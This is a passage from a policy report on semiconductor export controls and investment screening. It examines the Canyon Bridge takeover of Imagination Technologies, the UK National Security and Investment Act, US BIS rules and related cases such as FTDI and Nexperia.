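The evidence for this comes from unnamed people who spoke to one newspaper. They described Arm's prediction that the two governments would refuse, not an actual refusal, but the prediction was enough to stop the sale. Arm also had good reason to be careful, since its business depends far more on American customers than on any single Chinese one.

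Alibaba found other ways to get processors. It had already built the 128-core Yitian 710 server chip with an undisclosed core that used Arm's instruction set but was not a Neoverse V. Tom's Hardware guessed the core came from the Neoverse N series. Silicon UK reported that Arm was also working with Alibaba and other Chinese customers on designs that would comply with the rules. An Alibaba engineer complained that Western companies "won't sell good products to us even if we have money".

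In March 2026 Alibaba's research arm unveiled the XuanTie C950, a server processor based on RISC-V, the open instruction set. According to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026), Alibaba optimised it for cloud computing and lets customers adapt it for running AI models. The C950 is a general-purpose processor, so it does not replace a GPU. Its launch shows that Alibaba could launch its own server processor a little over three years after losing access to Neoverse V, but does not prove that the C950 matches Arm's best designs. In the meantime, the controls probably left Alibaba with slower processors and cost it money.

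### Rules based on intent

Black thinks lists of thresholds are too easy to get round. He told the Business and Trade Committee that a licence for a consumer design and a separate contract for design services can each be lawful, yet together give the customer something that should have needed an export licence. He would prefer rules based on what the parties intend. He compared the two approaches to accounting standards, where in his experience detailed rules led to more fraud because people became comfortable with them.

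Existing law already addresses part of this objection. Under the General Technology Note, design services that include the know-how required for a controlled chip need their own licence, even if the first contract was innocent. The dual-use list also has a clause against defeating the purpose of its controls, which the UK Government applies to controlled parts inside uncontrolled goods. The guide *Export controls* describes a British military end-use control that can require a licence for items that are not on any control list. Britain extended that control to China in 2022, after the disputed deals had begun.

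American rules also depend partly on what a supplier knows. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that sells a lot of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is a combined processing performance of 12 million, equal to 2,000 chips at the British threshold. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence.

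None of these rules covers know-how that falls below every threshold, goes to an unlisted civilian customer and later helps it build AI chips. A rule based on intent could cover it only if the government first decided which intentions were unlawful. Intending to help a Chinese company design better GPUs is not an obvious one to prohibit, because selling such help is Imagination's ordinary business. Intending to help a Chinese company replace British engineers with Chinese ones at a foreign state's request would be easier to condemn, but it would be hard to prove when only one witness has described the request, as with the Beijing meeting.

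Uncertainty about the rules can also delay or prevent harmless deals. Some suppliers that cannot tell what is lawful will apply for licences to be safe, and the government conceded in *UK strategic export controls 2025* that its licensing service had missed its published targets for the year. Others will turn customers away, as Arm did. A few months' delay on a harmless deal could be serious for a company as short of cash as Imagination.

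A narrower version of Black's idea looks better. A government could treat linked contracts with the same customer as one transaction and apply the existing thresholds to everything the customer receives under them. That would deal with his main example without anyone having to prove what the suppliers were thinking, although suppliers would have to disclose contracts they knew were linked.

### Checking designers at the foundry

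A chip design has to be manufactured, so the United States also makes foundries check who designed the chips they produce. A foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip for data centres unless it can show otherwise. Chips from designers that BIS has approved or authorised get easier treatment. When BIS introduced the system in January 2025, an approved packaging company could also clear a chip by confirming that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

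BIS narrowed these exceptions on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, which ones remain now depends on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Chinese company therefore gains less by setting up a design subsidiary abroad. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) reports that the aim was to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third countries. It also warns that Samsung's foundry and South Korean packaging companies, which had used the packaging route to process such orders quickly, could lose business.

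This check is easier to apply than controls on design licences, because a foundry can examine the layout and count its transistors, whereas an official reading an IP contract has to guess what the customer will build. It also works regardless of where the designer got its knowledge. But it depends on foundries that obey American rules, and Chinese designers can use SMIC if they accept slower chips. The parent test applies to the company that designs the chip, so an American or Korean chip does not appear to count as Chinese just because it contains a GPU core from Imagination, whose owner raised its money in China.

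The Entity List currently has no ownership test in force. BIS issued one, the affiliates rule, in September 2025. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions to foreign companies owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed parties, alone or together. Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* notes that this caused difficulties for businesses that could not easily find out who owned their customers. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks as part of a trade deal with China.

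The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the truce between the US and China. During the suspension, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOC Suspends Enforcement of the Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025), the restrictions cover only the listed company and parts of it that are not legally separate, such as branches. So if Moore Threads owned a separate design company in Europe, that company would face an ownership test when it ordered advanced chips from a foundry, but not automatically under the Entity List when it licensed a GPU design. A supplier that knew the design would go on to Moore Threads would still need a licence if US rules covered the design.

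## Can ownership screening and cooperation between allies close the gap?

Export controls apply when technology is transferred, but ownership screening can stop a risky buyer from acquiring it in the first place. In September 2017, the United States and Britain each faced a proposed purchase by Canyon Bridge, with the same Chinese state money behind both. The United States blocked one deal, and Britain let the other go ahead.

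### Two decisions on the same buyer

The American deal was for Lattice Semiconductor, which designs programmable chips. President Trump prohibited it on 13 September 2017 on the recommendation of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which screens foreign acquisitions. The White House's *Order Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor Corporation* (2017) relied on section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which requires only credible evidence that a foreign owner "might take action that threatens to impair the national security". The president therefore did not have to show that anyone planned to misuse Lattice's technology.

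The White House's *Statement from the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* gave four reasons. Two would have applied equally to Imagination: the possible transfer of intellectual property to the buyer, and the Chinese government's support for the deal. The other two were the American government's need for a secure chip supply and its use of Lattice products.

Black told the Business and Trade Committee that CFIUS had issued a "very damning note" calling Canyon Bridge an agent of the Chinese Communist Party. The published order and statement do not go that far. According to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *Trump Blocks China-Backed Fund from Buying Lattice Semiconductor*, Lattice's chief executive said the two companies had offered the US government control over Lattice's intellectual property. The US turned down the offer, and SecurityWeek quotes the Treasury's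 conclusion that the risk "cannot be resolved through mitigation".

Canyon Bridge announced its offer for Imagination nine days later. In the announcement, Imagination Technologies (2017) and the buyer said that Yitai Capital, "a Chinese state-owned enterprise", had committed about $1.5bn to Canyon Bridge. British ministers could therefore identify the source of the money without information from Washington.

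Ministers lacked a suitable law. Akin Gump's *Attempted Imagination Coup Triggers UK Push for More National Security Blocking Powers* (2020) explains that under the Enterprise Act 2002 they could normally intervene only if the target had a UK turnover above £70m or the merger created a group with more than 25% of a British market. Imagination's worldwide sales were £145.2m, and Apple provided about half of its revenue. Even if every other customer had been British, its UK turnover would have been only just over £70m, so it was almost certainly below the limit. Canyon Bridge had no British business to combine with Imagination, because its only other investment was a small stake in an American technology company. In 2018, after the sale, the government lowered the turnover limit to £1m for designers of computing hardware.

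So the British "approval" probably meant ministers raised no objection. Akin Gump, citing a letter from Tugendhat, reports that they accepted the deal because US law regulated Canyon Bridge and because China Reform was to remain a passive investor. Canyon Bridge later moved its legal home to the Cayman Islands, which undermined the first reason, and the second was only an assurance. The offer announcement also says only that the buyer "intends" to keep the British headquarters. When an MP at the Foreign Affairs Committee's 2020 hearing asked Bingham for a legal undertaking to stay in Britain, he replied that it was "something that we could consider", which suggests there was none.

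The case for allowing the sale was reasonable. According to Breakingviews (2020), the sale may have seemed an acceptable risk before the US-China trade war, when Imagination's value had slumped. Canyon Bridge offered shareholders 41.6% more than the market price, and the board considered it the best bidder on price and certainty. A minister who blocked the deal would have had to explain who else would fund the company.

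Imagination sold its MIPS processor business separately, to the American investor Tallwood, for $65m. Canyon Bridge's purchase of Imagination could not go ahead until that sale was complete. *How Chinese state-backed investors avoided US investment screening to acquire Imagination Technologies*, by Datenna, a company that sells data on Chinese ownership, reports speculation that the separate sale was meant to avoid CFIUS review, because MIPS was Imagination's American unit. The dates do not quite fit that explanation, because Imagination said on 4 May 2017 that it was exploring a sale of MIPS, and Canyon Bridge did not sign a confidentiality agreement with it until 30 May. Imagination probably decided to sell MIPS because it was losing Apple's royalties, but avoiding CFIUS could still explain why the sale became a condition of the takeover.

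### Who controlled the fund?

Canyon Bridge bought Imagination through a limited partnership, a fund in which the limited partners provide money and the general partner decides how to invest it. Bingham claimed that China Reform had no say over Imagination because it was only a limited partner.

The ownership chain is longer than it appears in most press reports. The Chinese government's state-assets agency owns China Reform, which holds 35.29% of China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVC). CVC owns all of Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong company, and Yitai holds 99% of the Canyon Bridge fund. The general partner, owned by the three Canyon Bridge partners, holds the remaining 1%.

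Bingham first told MPs that China Reform had provided 99% of the fund, but the company later corrected this to 35% (0.3529 × 0.99 = 0.349). The correction makes China Reform less dominant, but not the Chinese state, because CVC's other owners include subsidiaries of China Construction Bank and an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen. Zadro, Tebbitt and Burke (2025), in *How China's State Council Acquired British Semiconductor IP*, conclude that "ultimate control" leads directly to China's State Council. China Reform's stake alone does not prove that, because different state bodies can have different aims, but nearly all the money came from investors with links to the state.

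Black argued that Canyon Bridge's managers had a financial incentive to do what its investor wanted. A private equity fund normally has many investors and many investments, so no single investor can dictate to its managers. Canyon Bridge had one investor and, in practice, one investment. Bingham said that Imagination made up 95% of its assets. Black estimated that managers on the industry's usual 2% fee would earn $20m a year from a $1bn fund. On the $1.5bn in the offer announcement, the fee would be $30m. He told MPs that the investors "would just turn off the management fees" when they wanted something different.

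If that happened, Bingham's partners had a strong reason to do what China Reform wanted, whatever the partnership agreement said. Black gave no dates or amounts, so his claim needs payment records to support it. But the tribunal found that China Reform put pressure on Bingham over Black's dismissal, which fits Black's account better than the claim that China Reform had "no say".

Both descriptions could be accurate, because Bingham was talking about legal rights and Black about leverage. British law now covers both. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (NSIA), an investor can gain control by passing 25%, 50% or 75% of the shares or votes, or by gaining enough votes to pass or block resolutions. It can also gain control through a right or interest that enables it "materially to influence the policy" of the company. An investor able to cut off the managers' pay could well have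 that influence.

The material influence test, however, does not apply to someone who already holds a right or interest that gives them such influence. This makes it harder to deal with an investor whose existing influence grows. Suppose China Reform tried today to put its nominees on the board, as it did in 2020. If it had no influence beforehand, as Bingham says, a right to appoint half the directors would probably count as gaining control, and ministers could review it. If it already had influence, as Black says, ministers might have no new event to review.

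### What the NSIA can reach

The NSIA took effect on 4 January 2022. Buyers must notify the government before they cross a share or voting threshold in a company that does specified work in any of 17 sectors. HFW's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024) lists artificial intelligence and computing hardware among them. Without approval, the deal is void. Greenberg Traurig's *UK National Security and Investment Act* puts the maximum penalty at £10m or 5% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and five years in prison. Canyon Bridge would almost certainly have to notify the government if it made the same purchase now.

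Ministers can also "call in" a deal that the parties did not have to notify. They must normally do so within five years of the deal and within six months of learning of it. The power covers deals made on or after 12 November 2020. For deals made before the Act took effect, the five years run from 4 January 2022.

The Act covers companies and also assets such as designs, source code, specifications and trade secrets used in connection with activities in Britain. A person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to use it, or to use it to a greater extent than before, which is roughly what a licence grants.

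| Event | Could ministers call it in? |
|---|---|
| Canyon Bridge buys Imagination, November 2017 | No, three years too early |
| China Reform's nominees join the board in April 2020, had the plan gone ahead | No, seven months too early |
| Licence granted before 12 November 2020 | No |
| Licence granted between 12 November 2020 and 3 January 2022 | Yes, until 3 January 2027 at the latest |
| Further rights granted since 4 January 2022 | Yes, for up to five years |
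| A licensee hires one of Imagination's engineers | No |

The former insiders say Imagination made the disputed deals in 2020, so a difference of a few weeks could decide whether the Act covers them. Training and new documents from 2021 onwards might count separately if they gave the licensees rights to use more of the technology. The Act also treats an event that lasts more than one day as taking place on its last day, so the government could argue that the Act covers training that went on for two years.

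In practice, it is probably too late to review the licences. The final deadline for deals made before the Act took effect is 3 January 2027, but the six-month limit may already have passed. The BBC reported a transfer of Imagination's technology to China in November 2025, and Black repeated the allegation to MPs in May 2026. To get around that limit, officials would have to argue that they still did not know enough about the particular licences. Even if they succeeded, an order could stop further help to a licensee but could not take back what its engineers had already learned.

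Changing the rules for future licences would be more useful. Nobody has to notify the government of an asset deal, so officials depend on voluntary notifications, tips and their own monitoring. The Act lets ministers extend compulsory notification to assets by regulation, and they could require it for architectural licences of GPU designs and related training contracts without covering every routine software licence. This would add paperwork for companies such as Imagination and Arm, but they sign far fewer architectural licences than ordinary ones.

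### The NSIA in practice

In July 2022 the government used the Act to block the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. A month later it stopped a Hong Kong company from buying Pulsic, a Bristol company that makes chip-design software. The Manchester case is closer to Imagination's deals because the university was not being sold. In both cases ministers acted before the deal went through.

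They acted much later on FTDI, a company registered in Glasgow that designs chips for USB connections. According to the High Court's judgment in *FTDI Holding Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025), a British holding company bought 80.2% of FTDI on 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act took effect. Five Chinese funds under a state-backed manager were behind the holding company, so the structure resembled Canyon Bridge's.

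In July 2022, officials looked into a different Chinese company's interest in FTDI. That deal fell through, and they closed the case without realising that FTDI had already been sold. The head of the investment screening unit learned of the earlier purchase on 23 May 2023. Oliver Dowden, who had intervened at Imagination in 2020, called it in on 22 November, the last day of the six months allowed for doing so. The government ordered the buyer to sell its stake in November 2024, almost three years after the purchase.

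The buyer sued and lost. As Ashurst's *High Court rejects second judicial review challenge of NSIA final order* explains, the court held that the time limit can start running when officials in the unit become aware of a deal, not only when the minister does. But it accepted that the case officer had not grasped the significance of what she received in 2022. The court also found the published reasons "largely formulaic, uninformative and by no means comprehensive", yet upheld the order because the minister had adequate reasons. It gave great weight to his view of national security.

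The FTDI case shows that the government can trace a holding company to the investors behind it and undo a finished deal, but that this can take years. The government put interim restrictions on the company only in May 2024, so for over two years the Act did nothing to stop the new owners from learning what they wanted, and making them sell their shares does not take back anything they learned.

Black thinks governments' lack of will to follow up is a bigger problem than the rules themselves. The workload is large. Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee on Economic Security, Arms and Export Controls at its *UK Economic Security* (2025) hearing that the unit handled 70 or 80 cases a month. Aline Doussin, the trade lawyer, recalled that Britain attaches conditions to 4% or 5% of the deals it clears and France to almost 50%. She was not sure of the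 British figure and may have been thinking of the share of notified deals that Britain calls in for a full assessment, which is about the same. Most of the deals called in end without conditions.

The comparison does not show that Britain is soft on China, because the figures cover investors from every country and Britain receives many notifications of harmless deals. A better test would compare how the two countries treat similar Chinese purchases of chip companies.

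Conditions on the sale of Imagination could have been useful in 2017. Black suggested in 2020 that governments should insist on a majority of independent directors. Under the NSIA, ministers could require this and prior notice of any architectural licence as conditions of a purchase, and a buyer who broke them would commit a crime. Such conditions would be much stronger than an assurance that an investor will be passive. But someone would have to monitor compliance, and the US government concluded in the Lattice case that no conditions were adequate.

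The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars and other products, shows what can happen when a government steps in late. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia in 2019, before the Netherlands had a general screening law. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order under a 1952 emergency law, giving itself power over Nexperia's major decisions. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which packages most of its chips, and carmakers ran short of chips. The Dutch suspended the order in November. Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute, a think tank, told the Business and Trade Committee that the Dutch had accused Wingtech of transferring technology from Nexperia's site in Manchester.

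Imagination has no factory for China to close, so a late intervention in the company would be less likely to stop car production. But its knowledge is even easier to move than Nexperia's equipment.

### What allies could do together

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, suggested that the two decisions of 2017 revealed a lack of coordination. Black replied that, as he understood it, the Americans had communicated their concerns well, though he did not know whether Britain had understood them. In any case, the White House had published its reasons. A British law that allowed ministers to act on such concerns would have helped more than better communication.

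Shared risk assessments could still be useful in less obvious cases. In 2020 Black proposed scoring companies on how likely foreign control was to cause a problem and how much it could damage the economy and national security. The likelihood score would take into account how scarce a company's technology was. Governments would update the scores and watch for rising risks. Tobias Ellwood, who then chaired the Defence Committee, wanted the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) to agree standards with countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and France. Black supported this but thought each country should make its own decisions, because countries differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

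Goodman would add a faster route for investors from trusted countries, as he says CFIUS already does. This would free officials to spend more time on difficult cases, about a third of which he says involve China. But eligibility would have to depend on where the money comes from. In 2017 Britain was reassured by Canyon Bridge's California headquarters and American partners. Goodman also wants Britain to treat investors from Hong Kong like those from mainland China, which is sensible because Yitai was a Hong Kong company.

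The European Union already has a formal system for exchanging screening decisions. Doussin explained that when a deal affects more than one member state, their authorities have to talk to each other and can comment on the risks. Britain left that system with Brexit and has no equivalent. McFadden said his officials were in constant dialogue with allies, but that does not oblige anyone to pass on a warning. The most valuable information may be about deals that are abandoned before a decision. Doussin noted that most countries do not publish their rulings, so even specialists often cannot tell when an investor has withdrawn because a government was about to object. An agreement to share such cases confidentially would let Britain know when a rejected buyer was looking for another target.

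The British government has been cautious about larger reforms. In Hansard's *Business and Trade Committee* (2026), Byrne told the House of Commons that the government had accepted four of his committee's recommendations on economic security, partly accepted 11 and rejected 10. He welcomed its commitment to stronger alliances but regretted that it had no clear plan to overhaul coordination within government. He also said that allies, whom he did not name, feared Britain was the "weak link" in Western economic security.

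Stricter screening could drive away investment, and allies will not all accept the same losses. Goodman plays down the cost to Britain because China provides only 0.1% of its inward investment. That is reasonable for the economy as a whole, but screening could still hurt a company that needs a buyer quickly, as Imagination did in 2017. Greg Clark, the former business secretary, also worried in 2020 that founders may start their companies elsewhere if they expect trouble selling them later.

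Allies would also need to align their controls on technology, because a company can pass on its knowledge without changing owners. As Black warned, it can split the transfer into separate lawful contracts, and he told the Foreign Affairs Committee that key engineers may later go to work for the customer. Ownership screening might catch the contracts if the government treats them as asset deals, and common export rules would make it harder for the customer to buy the same help in another allied country. Hiring is much harder to control. Countries can enforce trade secret laws and restrict work on the most sensitive technology, but few would want to stop an ordinary chip engineer from changing jobs.
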